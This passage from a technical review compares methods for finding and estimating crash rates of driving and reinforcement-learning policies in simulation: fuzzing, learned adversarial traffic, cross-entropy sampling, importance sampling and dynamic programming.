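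If the estimate was switched off, the two studies agree that mutating sensitive starting states usually finds more failures than random testing. Even if it was switched on, the studies don't conflict, because full MDPFuzz also beat random testing in most of the replication. Kang and colleagues did not list the two versions as separate methods, so we can't tell from their study which is better.

### Many crashes of few kinds

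Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if the starting state or the path differs at all. Because positions are continuous, nearly every crash counts as different, so the 11,945 falls could include thousands of near-copies. Kang and colleagues therefore also clustered the crashes, once by starting situation and once by what happened during the run.

| Method | CARLA, clusters by start | CARLA, clusters by behaviour | Walking robot, clusters by behaviour |
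| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 6.2 | 15.8 |
| MDPFuzz | 4.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| CureFuzz | 12.0 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 10.0 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 4.0 | 4.2 | 16.4 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes formed only two clusters of behaviour, while random testing's 157 formed about six. Two is probably the lowest possible count, because the measure used to choose the number of clusters can only be calculated for two or more. Mazouni and Gotlieb saw a similar pattern in their CARLA results, where random testing's failures were widely spread and the fuzzers' were bunched together. A developer who wants to know how many different things are wrong with a policy may therefore learn more from random testing, even though it finds fewer crashes.

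CureFuzz was designed to find crashes from varied starting situations, and its CARLA crashes came from the widest range. But its crashes for the robot formed only two clusters of behaviour, so starting from varied situations doesn't guarantee finding different kinds of failure.

Kang and colleagues single out SeqDivFuzz for finding diverse crashes, but their own statistical comparison across the tasks gives little support for this. No two methods differed significantly in the variety of starting situations, and random testing, G-Model and QDFuzz ranked ahead of SeqDivFuzz in the variety of behaviour.

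### Using the crashes for retraining and warnings

Crashes can also serve as training data. Pang and colleagues labelled the ACAS Xu crash sequences with the correct actions and trained the networks further. A new 12-hour search then found 29 crashes, down from 139, while average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts hardly changed. But the same fuzzer supplied the training data and ran the test, so the networks may have learned mainly to handle the failures it tends to find.

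Kang and colleagues checked for this by retraining the walking robot separately on each method's crashes, then testing each retrained version with all six methods. Crash data made up 10% of the training memory but had ten times the usual weight, so the robot practised on it slightly more than half the time.

By its own test, QDFuzz gave the biggest improvement. After the robot was retrained on its data, QDFuzz found 1,414 crashes, down 42% from 2,418. But when MDPFuzz tested the same retrained robot, it found 31% more crashes than before retraining, and random testing found 15% more. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's data reduced the crashes found by all six methods, by between 2% and 80%.

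On the 1,000 random starts, the original robot failed in 16 and the QDFuzz-trained robot failed in 19, about 15 of which the original had handled. Retraining fixed most of the old failures but introduced a similar number of new ones, much as the CRASH ego vehicles got worse against older adversaries.

The crash counts before retraining are also lower than in the main comparison, and Kang and colleagues don't explain why. The count is 2,418 instead of 7,330 for QDFuzz, and 8,952 instead of 11,945 for MDPFuzz. These gaps are larger than the improvements from retraining with the same methods' data, so it would take repeated experiments to establish how much retraining helped.

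They also trained classifiers that use 25 steps of observations and actions to predict a fall. The classifiers were between 93% and 100% accurate, even on crashes found by a different method. However, the crash examples were always the last 25 steps before the fall, so these classifiers, like STARLA's, may mostly recognize failures already under way.

False alarms would matter too, because falls are rare. A typical false-alarm rate was 0.24% of normal 25-step segments. A full 300-step run has 12 segments, so if errors were independent, about 3% of safe runs would trigger a false alarm, nearly twice the share of runs in which the robot falls.

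### What applies to policies that choose manoeuvres

None of these studies tested a policy that picks driving manoeuvres such as "lane left". Several of the other policies do have discrete actions:

| Task | Tested by | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | Pang and colleagues, Mazouni and Gotlieb, He and colleagues | Discrete: fly on, or turn weakly or strongly to either side |
| Cart-Pole | Mazouni and Gotlieb | Discrete: push left or right |
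| Taxi | Mazouni and Gotlieb | Discrete: four moves, pick up, drop off |
| MountainCar | Kang and colleagues | Discrete: accelerate left or right, or coast |
| Walking robot | All four studies | Continuous: leg speeds |
| Coop Navi | Pang and colleagues, Mazouni and Gotlieb, He and colleagues | Direction and speed; the studies don't say if discrete |
| Lunar Lander | Mazouni and Gotlieb | Engine control; the study doesn't say if discrete |
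| CARLA, both policies | Pang and colleagues, He and colleagues | Steering, throttle and brake; the studies don't say if discrete |
| CARLA, one policy | Mazouni and Gotlieb | The study doesn't say which policy or action type |
| CARLA, Roach | Kang and colleagues | The study doesn't give the action type |

ACAS Xu is the closest match because its five commands resemble meta-actions, although its networks were trained on labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning. It was also the task where dropping the familiarity estimate helped most. The CARLA results concern driving, but those policies can correct a mistake within a fraction of a second, even if they choose from a fixed list of steering angles.

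The method would work unchanged in highway-env, since it never uses the policy's actions. But its sensitivity score may behave differently with discrete actions, because a tiny change in the starting state can switch the policy from IDLE to LANE_LEFT. If moving a car by 10 centimetres causes that switch and lowers the total reward by 5, the sensitivity is 50. The search would therefore favour starting states where two manoeuvres have nearly equal Q-values, whether or not either is dangerous.

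The usual highway reward is also a poor guide, because it drops for slow driving but not for near misses. MDPFuzz would therefore keep a mutated start that only puts the ego vehicle behind slow traffic. A tester could instead guide the search with the smallest gap or time to collision during the run.

Changing only the starting state also leaves the background drivers as orderly as before. A fuzzer that varied only the starting positions behind a rule-based lead car would probably have missed the weakness that Doreste and colleagues exposed by having the lead car act at random. It would have to mutate the lead car's manoeuvres as well.

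## Learned adversaries compared with simpler search

A tester can train an adversary by reinforcement learning to control the background cars, or can sample manoeuvres for them and keep the ones that cause failures. Two comparisons help to judge whether the training is worth the effort, but neither tests a learned policy with discrete actions. The cars under test are rule-based in one and driven by a neural network with continuous steering, throttle and braking in the other, so the evidence is about the search methods rather than discrete-action policies.

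### Scoring an attack with temporal logic

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, put an adversary in front of several cars that use adaptive cruise control and the MOBIL lane-change rules. The cars drive in a single-lane line (a platoon) in one scenario and on a highway with several lanes in the other.

The adversary has to make the other cars crash into each other without endangering itself, which rules out the ramming seen in some of the CRASH collisions. Chang and colleagues write this goal in metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The formula requires that two of the victims at some point get closer to each other than a safe distance, and that the adversary's own gap to the car behind always stays above that distance.

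A run's robustness score measures how far it was from meeting the goal. For a required gap, the score at each moment is the actual gap minus the safe distance. "Always" takes the lowest score over the run, "at some point" takes the highest, "not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the lower of the two scores.

Suppose the safe distance is 2 metres, the adversary's gap never falls below 6 metres, and the victims never get closer to each other than 5 metres. The adversary's part scores 6 − 2 = 4 and the victims' part scores 2 − 5 = −3. The run takes the lower score, −3, so the attack failed by 3 metres. If two victims had come within 1.5 metres of each other, the run would have scored 0.5, and any positive score counts as a successful attack, or counter-example. Chang and colleagues don't publish the safe distance they used, so some of their counter-examples may be near misses.

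### The cross-entropy method

The simpler search is the cross-entropy method. In its usual form it works like this:

1. Describe the adversary's manoeuvre with a few numbers, such as when it brakes and how hard, and pick a broad probability distribution for them.
2. Draw a batch of values and simulate each one.
3. Keep the best runs, for instance the top tenth by robustness score.
4. Refit the distribution to the values in those runs and go back to step 2.

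If the first batch of braking times averages 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 4, and the best tenth average 14 seconds with a standard deviation of 1, the method samples the next batch around 14 seconds. It also works with discrete manoeuvres, where the distribution is a table of probabilities. If the lead car brakes in the third second in 7 of the 10 best runs, the probability of braking in that second becomes 0.7.

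Searching over a few numbers that define a manoeuvre takes little compute and needs no neural network, but someone has to write the template that turns those numbers into the manoeuvre. If the template is fixed, the adversary can't respond to what the victims do. The sampling distribution can also narrow around the first weakness found, after which most new samples repeat it.

Chang and colleagues' learned adversary has no template and chooses its own acceleration and steering from 346 numbers from its laser scanners. They trained it with soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions that rewards varied behaviour during training. The adversary earns reward during a run for driving forward and fast, then one fixed amount at the end if the attack succeeds and another if it fails. An attack that missed by 10 centimetres therefore earns the same final reward as one that missed by 30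 metres. Cross-entropy sampling can use that difference in distance to rank the runs.

### More counter-examples per simulation, fewer per second

The counts are averages of four repetitions. The last column assumes that one sample is one simulation.

| Scenario | Method | Counter-examples per 1,000 samples | Seconds per simulation | Seconds per counter-example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 7 |
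| Platoon | Learned adversary | 104 | 7.3 | 70 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 19 |
| Several lanes | Learned adversary | 155 | 7.2 | 47 |

Sampling easily outperforms the learned adversary in the platoon scenario. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the scenario is narrow and the template already favours behaviour that works there. With several lanes, the learned adversary finds 31% more counter-examples per sample than sampling does, so they call it more sample-efficient.

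However, the learned adversary's simulations take more than three times as long as those of cross-entropy sampling. In the two hours the adversary needs for 1,000 simulations, cross-entropy sampling could run about 3,270 and find about 385 counter-examples, if its success rate held. To match that, the adversary would need to take less than 2.9 seconds per simulation. Chang and colleagues don't explain the difference in time. Processing the scanner data might account for it, or the runs might last longer.

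The amount of computation used for training is also unclear. The scores are "measured over 1000 samples", which could mean 1,000 runs during training or 1,000 runs of a finished adversary. In the second case, the sample count and the seconds per simulation may not include training. Chang (2026), in *Interpretable Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, writes that robust agents in general need millions of interactions with their environment, so the omitted computation could be large.

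The counter-examples also differ in variety and quality:

| Scenario | Method | Discrepancy (lower is better) | Dispersion (lower is better) | Risk (higher is better) | Divergence from normal driving (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platoon | Cross-entropy | 0.111 | 0.954 | 0.174 | 1.067 |
| Platoon | Learned adversary | 0.094 | 0.903 | 0.113 | 0.883 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 0.092 | 0.852 | 0.233 | 0.087 |
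| Several lanes | Learned adversary | 0.147 | 0.830 | 0.402 | 0.009 |

Discrepancy and dispersion measure coverage. Each counter-example becomes a point described by features such as which cars crashed and how hard the cars accelerated. Discrepancy is low when the points are spread evenly, and dispersion is low when they leave no large empty region. In the platoon, the learned adversary does better than the sampler on both measures with a fifth as many points. Extra points can only fill gaps, so many of the sampler's 528 counter-examples are probably near-copies. On several lanes, the learned adversary's points are clearly less evenly spread, and its small lead in dispersion is not much larger than the variation between repetitions. Chang and colleagues' conclusion cites only the coverage scores from the platoon.

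The risk score combines features such as the speed of the colliding cars and how hard they were braking. The learned adversary's crashes score much higher on several lanes, its best result in the study, but lower in the platoon.

Chang and colleagues also claim that the learned adversary's counter-examples are more realistic, but the evidence is weak. The adversary's divergence scores are lower in both scenarios, by 0.18 and 0.08, but the standard deviations range from 0.15 to 0.77. One score, an average of four values, is 0.009 ± 0.171. With a spread that large, some of the four values must be negative. A true divergence of this kind is never negative, so the estimates must be rough.

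The study has no random baseline either, so it can't show how much of the sampler's success comes from refitting the distribution and how much comes from a good template.

### MORLOT and its win over random generation

In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) built MORLOT, a learned tester that makes discrete changes to the traffic scene. They used it in the CARLA simulator to test TransFuser, a neural network that drives from camera and laser data.

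Each scene has a car ahead of the ego vehicle and one pedestrian. At every simulator step, MORLOT picks one of 17 small changes, such as raising the lead car's throttle by 0.1, thickening the fog or speeding up the pedestrian. The aim is to make the ego vehicle break six requirements: stay in lane, avoid hitting the car ahead, avoid hitting the pedestrian, avoid hitting fixed objects, arrive in time, and obey traffic lights.

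MORLOT uses the older form of Q-learning, which stores Q-values in a table instead of a network as DQNs do. It keeps one table per requirement. For most requirements, the reward is 1 divided by the distance to a violation, or a million when the violation happens. At each step, MORLOT uses the table for the unbroken requirement that had the highest reward at the previous step. If the ego vehicle is 10 metres from the lead car and 20 metres from the pedestrian, MORLOT tries to make it hit the lead car.

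Ul Haq and colleagues ran every method for four hours on each of three routes, and repeated this ten times. MORLOT broke significantly more requirements than random changes or either of two genetic searches. The difference was largest for collisions with the car ahead, which only MORLOT found. It found at least one in all ten runs on both the straight road and the left turn, and in two of the ten on the right turn.

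### How the replication explained the win

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* reran the experiment with 20 repetitions and traced most of this advantage to how the code counted collisions.

When the code's "RL" setting is on, MORLOT reads the simulator's collision sensors after every step and then deletes the record. Random generation checks the record only at the end of a run, when most of it is gone, so it has to rely on the distance between the centres of two objects. That distance can stay above zero while their edges touch. The published code had the setting on by default, so it failed to count some collisions that random generation caused.

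| Average violations in four hours | MORLOT | Random, setting off | Random, setting on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight road, all requirements | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn, all requirements | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn, all requirements | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |
| Left turn, collisions with the car ahead | 9.60 | 9.20 | 0.00 |

With the setting off, as it should be for random generation, the two methods are statistically indistinguishable. With it on, the random results match those in the original paper, which is good evidence that it was on in the original comparison. The setting may also have affected the genetic searches, since they too recorded no collisions with the car ahead, but Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun them.

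They also investigated why MORLOT did no better than chance. The main cause is that its table had a separate row for every exact state. The state has 19 variables, and the code stored their values without rounding, so speeds of 8.31 and 8.32 m/s led to different rows. The number of rows grew almost in line with the number of steps, so MORLOT rarely returned to a state and could not use what it had learned. Ul Haq and colleagues' paper describes rounding the values, but that might not have been enough, because even in steps of 2.5, the weather, fog and light settings alone have about 100,000 combinations.

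MORLOT's rule for choosing between requirements also wasted time. Once MORLOT had violated the easy ones, it mostly tried to make the ego vehicle hit fixed objects, because the vehicle was often near one and the reward was high, but no method ever caused such a collision.

### A deep Q-network in place of the table

Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the tables with a DQN, which can treat similar states alike, and gave it a single goal, initially a collision with the car ahead. All training took place within the same four hours, so this comparison definitely includes training time, whereas Chang and colleagues' comparison may not.

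The DQN found about twice as many collisions as random generation on the straight road and the right turn, and significantly fewer on the left turn. A table-based learner with the same single goal did no better than random generation. Giamattei and colleagues later repeated the test for leaving the lane and for hitting the pedestrian. The numbers below are the average violations random generation found in the replication, then how the DQN compared in the later tests.

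| Goal | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit the car ahead | 1.50, DQN better | 9.20, DQN worse | 0.45, DQN better |
| Leave the lane | 0.20, no clear difference | 4.90, no clear difference | 0.00, no clear difference |
| Hit the pedestrian | 3.85, DQN worse | 1.25, no clear difference | 3.10, DQN worse |

The DQN was significantly better in two cases out of nine and significantly worse in three. Giamattei and colleagues conclude that learning is promising where random generation rarely succeeds. The table is consistent with this, as are the results in two of the unclear cases. On the straight road, the DQN made the ego vehicle leave its lane in 3 runs out of 20, compared with 1 for random generation, and on the right turn it did so in 2, compared with 0. But these counts are small, and the pattern was identified from the same results, so it needs to be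 tested on new data.

The left turn shows how a reward can lead an adversary away from failures. Most of the collisions there happen when the lead car drives straight into an obstacle at the start of the bend and stops with its tail in the ego vehicle's lane. Random changes tend to cancel out, so a randomly controlled car goes straight and hits the obstacle by luck. The DQN was rewarded for being close to the ego vehicle, so it steered closer and missed the obstacle.

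The DQN also had little time to learn. Ul Haq and colleagues report five minutes per simulation, so four hours allow about 50 simulations, and the DQN explored mostly at random in the early ones. The lead-car adversary of Doreste and colleagues had 2,000 training episodes and simpler choices. Only 4 of MORLOT's 17 actions control the lead car, and each has such a small effect that the tester must repeat it many times. Giamattei and colleagues recommend meta-actions such as "change lane", held for several steps, and positions measured relative to the ego vehicle.

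Doreste and colleagues' adversary, which used such meta-actions, caused collisions in 95% of episodes, compared with 39% for random actions. A learned adversary can therefore outperform random actions on easy targets too, if it has enough training and a manageable set of choices.

### When training an adversary pays

A learned adversary helps most when the attack depends on reacting to the ego vehicle, for example by luring it into accelerating and then braking. A search that fixes the manoeuvre in advance needs the right timing for every starting position. But many failures don't require the adversary to react. In Giamattei and colleagues' tests, the ego vehicle crashed whenever the lead car stopped partly in its lane. Cross-entropy sampling over two numbers, the moment to swerve and the steering angle, would probably find that weakness quickly, though nobody has tried it.

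The quality of the template also matters. On a single lane, an adversary can do little except speed up and brake, so a person can write a good template in minutes, and sampling outperformed the learned adversary by a factor of five. With several lanes, an adversary has many more ways to cause trouble, and the sampler's yield fell by more than three-quarters while the learned adversary's rose. A tester can also combine the two approaches. *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) describes the high variance of learned actions as a serious problem that makes tuning tedious, and uses prior knowledge of the driving situation to reduce what the adversary has to learn.

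A learned adversary also needs many tests to make up for its training. Suppose the multi-lane adversary needed 10,000 training simulations that Chang and colleagues' count leaves out. If it found 155 counter-examples per 1,000 simulations and the sampler found 118, it would need about 32,000 more simulations to catch up. Measured in seconds at the reported speeds, it would never catch up. For a tester who wants a few dozen crashes from one version of a policy, random testing or sampling is the better place to start. Fuzzing, which beat random testing on most tasks in the MDPFuzz replication, is another option that takes little compute.

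Training an adversary is easier to justify if it can test many situations or many versions of a policy. Chang reports that the learned adversary copes with new starting positions, but gives no figures. Ul Haq and colleagues hoped to reuse MORLOT's tables on later versions of a driving system, but left this to future work. In the CRASH experiments, however, an adversary trained against one version of the ego vehicle could do much worse against another.

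## Estimating how often a policy crashes

The direct way to estimate how often a policy would crash among normal drivers is to simulate normal traffic and count crashes, but with a good policy this takes an enormous number of runs. Importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester makes dangerous behaviour by the background cars more common than in real traffic, then counts each resulting crash as only a fraction of a crash. The share of crashes in a search, such as the 95% behind Doreste and colleagues' trained adversary, doesn't measure how often a policy would crash among normal drivers.

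### Counting a crash as a fraction

Suppose the only danger in a run is that another car cuts in. This happens naturally with probability 0.001, and the ego vehicle then crashes one time in ten, so the true crash rate is 0.0001 per run. Estimating this rate to within ±30% at 95% confidence takes about 43 crashes, because the relative error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of crashes. Random testing needs about 427,000 runs to produce that many.

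Now the tester makes the cut-in happen with probability 0.2. The ego vehicle crashes in 2% of runs, so 2,100 runs produce about 42 crashes. Cut-ins are 200 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/200, or 0.005. The estimate is 42 × 0.005 / 2,100 = 0.0001, with about the same precision as before.

The general formula is

estimated crash rate = (W₁C₁ + W₂C₂ + … + WₙCₙ) / n

where n is the number of runs and C is 1 for a run that crashes and 0 for any other. The weight W is the run's probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the test. If the background drivers make several choices in a run, W is the product of one ratio p(u | s) / q(u | s) per choice, where p is the natural probability of manoeuvre u in state s and q is its probability in the test. The ego vehicle's own choices cancel out because the policy is the same in both, so black-box access is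 enough. A tester who can identify valid failures could set C to 1 only for those, and so estimate how often the policy has avoidable crashes.

### Crashes that the test leaves out

Every crash that can happen in natural traffic must also be possible in the test. Suppose the example has a second danger: the car ahead brakes hard with probability 0.0005, and the ego vehicle then crashes one time in five. This adds another 0.0001, so the true rate is 0.0002. If the test includes cut-ins but no hard braking, the estimate will be 0.0001, and more runs will make it more precise without correcting the error.

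Making the missing crash barely possible doesn't help much. If the test includes hard braking with probability 0.00001, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test. But a single test of 2,100 runs has only a 0.4% chance of containing a crash caused by hard braking. The estimate is about half the true rate if the test contains no such crash, while one such crash, with its weight of 50, raises the estimate to more than 100 times the true rate.

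A trained DQN adversary therefore can't be used to estimate a crash rate, because in any given state all its manoeuvres but one have probability zero. Doreste and colleagues' random lead car meets the condition, since it picks each of its five manoeuvres with probability 0.2, but its weights would be extremely uneven. Suppose real drivers hold their course in 97% of seconds and change lanes to the left in 1%. Nineteen seconds of holding course followed by a left lane change would have a weight of about 500 billion. The random car would produce that sequence about once in 100 trillion attempts, so the test would miss an ordinary kind of crash.

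### Natural driving as a table of probabilities

Calculating the weights requires the natural probability of each manoeuvre. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) took these probabilities from recordings of ordinary drivers in two University of Michigan programmes. They used only highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s on dry roads in daylight, which left more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

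Each second, a background car in highway-env draws one of 33 manoeuvres from tables of probabilities: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s² in steps of 0.2. The tables come from recordings of drivers, which are sorted into six situations, such as free driving, following another car and cutting in. The probability of a manoeuvre in a given state is the share of recorded moments in that state when drivers made it. If drivers at a certain gap and speed braked at 2 m/s² in 30 of 10,000 moments, the probability is 0.003.

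Du and Driggs-Campbell thought that a full probability model of this kind might be infeasible for eight cars. Feng and colleagues made it manageable by assuming that all drivers choose their actions simultaneously and independently. This assumption overestimates the probability of some combinations of actions, as in the earlier example of two cars moving into the same gap, which introduces error into the estimated crash rate.

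Over about 20,000 km of simulation, the speeds and gaps were very similar to the recorded ones, but this is a weak check on rare behaviour. No background driver in the model can brake harder than 4 m/s², and a manoeuvre never recorded in a given state has probability zero. Crashes that depend on such behaviour never occur even in the natural simulation, so importance sampling can't recover them.

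### Disturbing one car at a time

Changing the behaviour of every car would multiply many ratios together and make the weights uneven, as with the random lead car. Feng and colleagues therefore disturb at most one car per second:

1. For each manoeuvre open to each background car, multiply its natural probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash with the ego vehicle. The result is the manoeuvre's criticality.
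2. Add up the criticalities for each car and select the car with the highest total, provided that it exceeds a threshold.
3. With probability ε, draw this car's manoeuvre from the natural table. Otherwise, draw it in proportion to criticality.
4. Draw every other car's manoeuvre from the natural table.

Suppose the selected car has a natural probability of 0.001 of cutting in and the same probability of braking. Cutting in has a 10% chance of leading to a crash, braking has a 2% chance, and the car's other manoeuvres are harmless. The criticalities are 0.0001 and 0.00002, so the cut-in makes up five-sixths of the total. With ε = 0.5, the cut-in's probability in the test is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.833, or about 0.42, and its weight is 0.0024. Harmless manoeuvres have a weight of 2.

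Drawing from the natural table part of the time guards against mistakes in step 1. When ε is 0.5, a dangerous manoeuvre whose chance of a crash is wrongly estimated as zero still occurs at least half as often as in natural traffic. No single ratio can exceed 1/ε.

The method treats the policy as a black box, so it estimates the chances of a crash using a surrogate model, a car that follows the rule-based IDM and a randomised version of MOBIL. For car-following, it uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe outcome, so the Q-value of a background car's manoeuvre is the probability that it leads to a crash. Learning these values took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For lane changes, the method predicts which car will end up following which, then uses the car-following values.

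### Thousands of times fewer tests

Feng and colleagues tested two ego vehicles. AV-I is rule-based and uses IDM and MOBIL. AV-II learned to drive by deep reinforcement learning, but the article doesn't specify whether it chooses from a list of discrete manoeuvres. Each test covered 400 metres, and testing continued until the relative error reached 30%.

| | AV-I (rule-based) | AV-II (learned) |
| --- | --- | --- |
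| Miles per crash in natural traffic | 513,000 | 1,540,000 |
| Tests needed in natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed with disturbed cars | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |

On 500 processor cores, the natural simulation took 65 hours for AV-II, while the disturbed version took 4 to 17 seconds. The exact saving is uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the disturbed tests ten times at each of three values of ε, AV-II needed 2,270 to 9,400 tests on average, far fewer than the 23,200 they report elsewhere in the article, and they don't explain the difference. A rule that stops testing once the estimate looks precise can also stop too early, before a rare crash with a large weight has occurred.

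AV-II crashed in 4.6% of the disturbed tests, compared with about one in 6 million natural tests. Treating 4.6% as the natural crash rate would overstate the danger by a factor of nearly 300,000. After weighting, the total crash rate agreed with the natural simulation, as did the rates for five types of crash, such as rear-end collisions and sideswipes during lane changes.

AV-II also left smaller gaps than AV-I in natural traffic, yet it crashed a third as often per mile. A tester who compared only following distances would have wrongly judged AV-I safer. The crash rate is an imperfect comparison too, because it includes collisions in which a background car hit the ego vehicle from behind or swerved into it.

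The biggest risk is that a learned policy has a weakness that the surrogate lacks. Suppose AV-II had a flaw that caused one crash per million natural tests, about six times its measured crash rate. If the surrogate handled those situations safely, the test would not make them more common, and 23,200 tests would have only about a 2% chance of including such a crash. The agreement with the natural simulation is good evidence against a flaw that common in AV-II, but a tester can't repeat this check for every new policy without running the long simulation the method is supposed to replace. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) and *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) continue the work on adapting the test to the policy.

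### Training the background traffic on critical moments

The 2021 method sets the test probabilities with a hand-written formula. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set them instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to train such a network because almost all driving is uneventful, so few steps are useful for training. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the steps in which no crash is close and joins the remaining ones, so the network trains only on critical moments. "Critical" here refers to the estimated chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second, not to a gap between Q-values.

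In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled the eight cars nearest the ego vehicle, choosing from the same 33 manoeuvres for each, and received a reward of 20 for every crash. Deleting uncritical steps removed 99.3% of the data, including every step of 80.5% of episodes. Trained on the remaining data, the network learned to make the ego vehicle crash more often, whereas the same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

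The error of a crash-rate estimate depends on the average squared weight of the crashes, so a network that simply causes more crashes is not enough. The network therefore receives a penalty for each crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. It can reduce the penalty by making the naturally likely crashes more common in the test, which lowers their weights.

The training data also had to come from a fixed set of test probabilities. When the network generated its own data, crashes became more common during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate.

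On a two-lane highway, reaching a relative error of 30% took about 91,000 tests with the trained traffic and 190 million with natural traffic, or about 2,100 times as many. The network also worked for a second ego vehicle without further training, reducing the number of tests by a factor of about 1,000. This is better evidence of reuse than Ul Haq and colleagues had for MORLOT's tables, though two ego vehicles are few. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. Across all their experiments, they report reductions by factors of between 1,000 and 100,000.

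The natural benchmark contains too few crashes to check the estimate's accuracy closely. In 234 million natural tests with a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, the ego vehicle crashed about 37 times. That gives a 95% margin of error of about 32% for the overall crash rate, and a larger one for each type of crash. The trained traffic produced about 10,000 crashes in 3.15 million tests, so its estimate may well be more precise than the benchmark. Even so, the comparison can't reveal a bias of 10% or 20%.

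### Learning where to look from weaker versions

A tester who has the policy's training records may not need a surrogate. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict failures from the starting conditions, using episodes from earlier versions of the agent. Those versions fail more often, so they provide enough examples to train on. The network's inputs also include how far training had progressed and, where it varied, how much random exploration the agent was using.

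The paper's driving agent steers a car around a track with no other traffic, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. The starting condition is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. At test time the agent takes its most likely action, which suggests that it chooses from a discrete list, but the paper doesn't state this.

To find a failure, the search draws 1,000 random tracks, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent crashes. Across five agents, the search needed a median of 5 runs, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The median search took about a minute of computing time, or about six minutes including training the predictor, compared with 2.7 hours for random testing. The starting conditions that had caused failures in training could not replace the predictor, because the finished agents handled all of those that could occur in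 the test.

Uesato and colleagues estimate the failure rate by favouring risky tracks in proportion to the square root of their predicted failure probability. If that probability is 0.01 for one track and 0.0001 for an equally common one, the test uses the riskier track 10 times as often, not 100 times. This weighting gives the most precise estimate when chance also affects the outcome on a given track.

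This method needed 750 runs to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. That reduction of about 14 times is much smaller than in the highway studies, but this agent also failed far more often. A factor of three is also a loose target. For a true rate of 0.001, it allows any estimate from 0.00033 to 0.003.

Uesato and colleagues also used failure estimates to choose among 50 versions of a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those versions. The guided test picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the last version would have been a poor choice, as it was for one of the CRASH retraining schemes.

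This method depends on the finished policy failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. If the policy has developed a new way to fail, the predictor may rate the starting conditions that lead to it as safe, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests in parallel and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The developer of a highway DQN could try the method with little effort, using the cars' starting positions and speeds in place of the track shape.

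### Working backwards from the crash

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, start from the crash instead. Adaptive stress testing looks for the single most likely path to failure, whereas they try to reproduce all failures in their natural proportions. Let v(s) be the probability of a crash from state s. It is 1 in a crash, 0 once a run has ended safely, and otherwise

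v(s) = sum over all disturbances x of p(x | s) · v(s′)

where s′ is the state that disturbance x leads to. Dynamic programming solves this by working back from the crash states. The test then draws each disturbance with probability p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s). This is the same rule as drawing in proportion to criticality, so the cut-in from the earlier example would again get five-sixths of the probability. If v were exact, every run from a state where a crash is possible would end in one, and every crash would have the same weight, v(start). The tester would then have no need to sample, since v(start) is already the crash rate.

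Exact values can be computed only for small problems. Corso and colleagues tested a rule-based car turning left at a T-junction. With 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and a turn signal, each car has 900 possible states. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, and five have about 590 trillion. So for the five-car scene, they solved four two-car problems, each pairing the ego vehicle with one other car, and trained a network to combine the results.

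The other cars can speed up, slow down, switch their turn signals or change whether they plan to turn. Corso and colleagues chose the probabilities of these disturbances themselves because they had no traffic data. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a crash.

| Test distribution | Two cars | Five cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural probabilities | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
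| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | 22.2% |

Only the top row estimates a crash rate, and that estimate applies only to the invented probabilities. The other rows are unweighted, so they show how efficiently each method finds crashes. Making all disturbances equally likely found a fair number of crashes, but these required far less likely behaviour than the crashes dynamic programming found.

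The cross-entropy method did well against a platoon of cars but barely beat natural traffic in the two-car scene. Uesato and colleagues argue that the method works poorly when the only signal is whether a rare failure occurred, because the early batches contain too few failures to learn from. Chang and colleagues could rank their runs by how close they came to failing. This may explain the difference, but Corso and colleagues don't say which signal they used.

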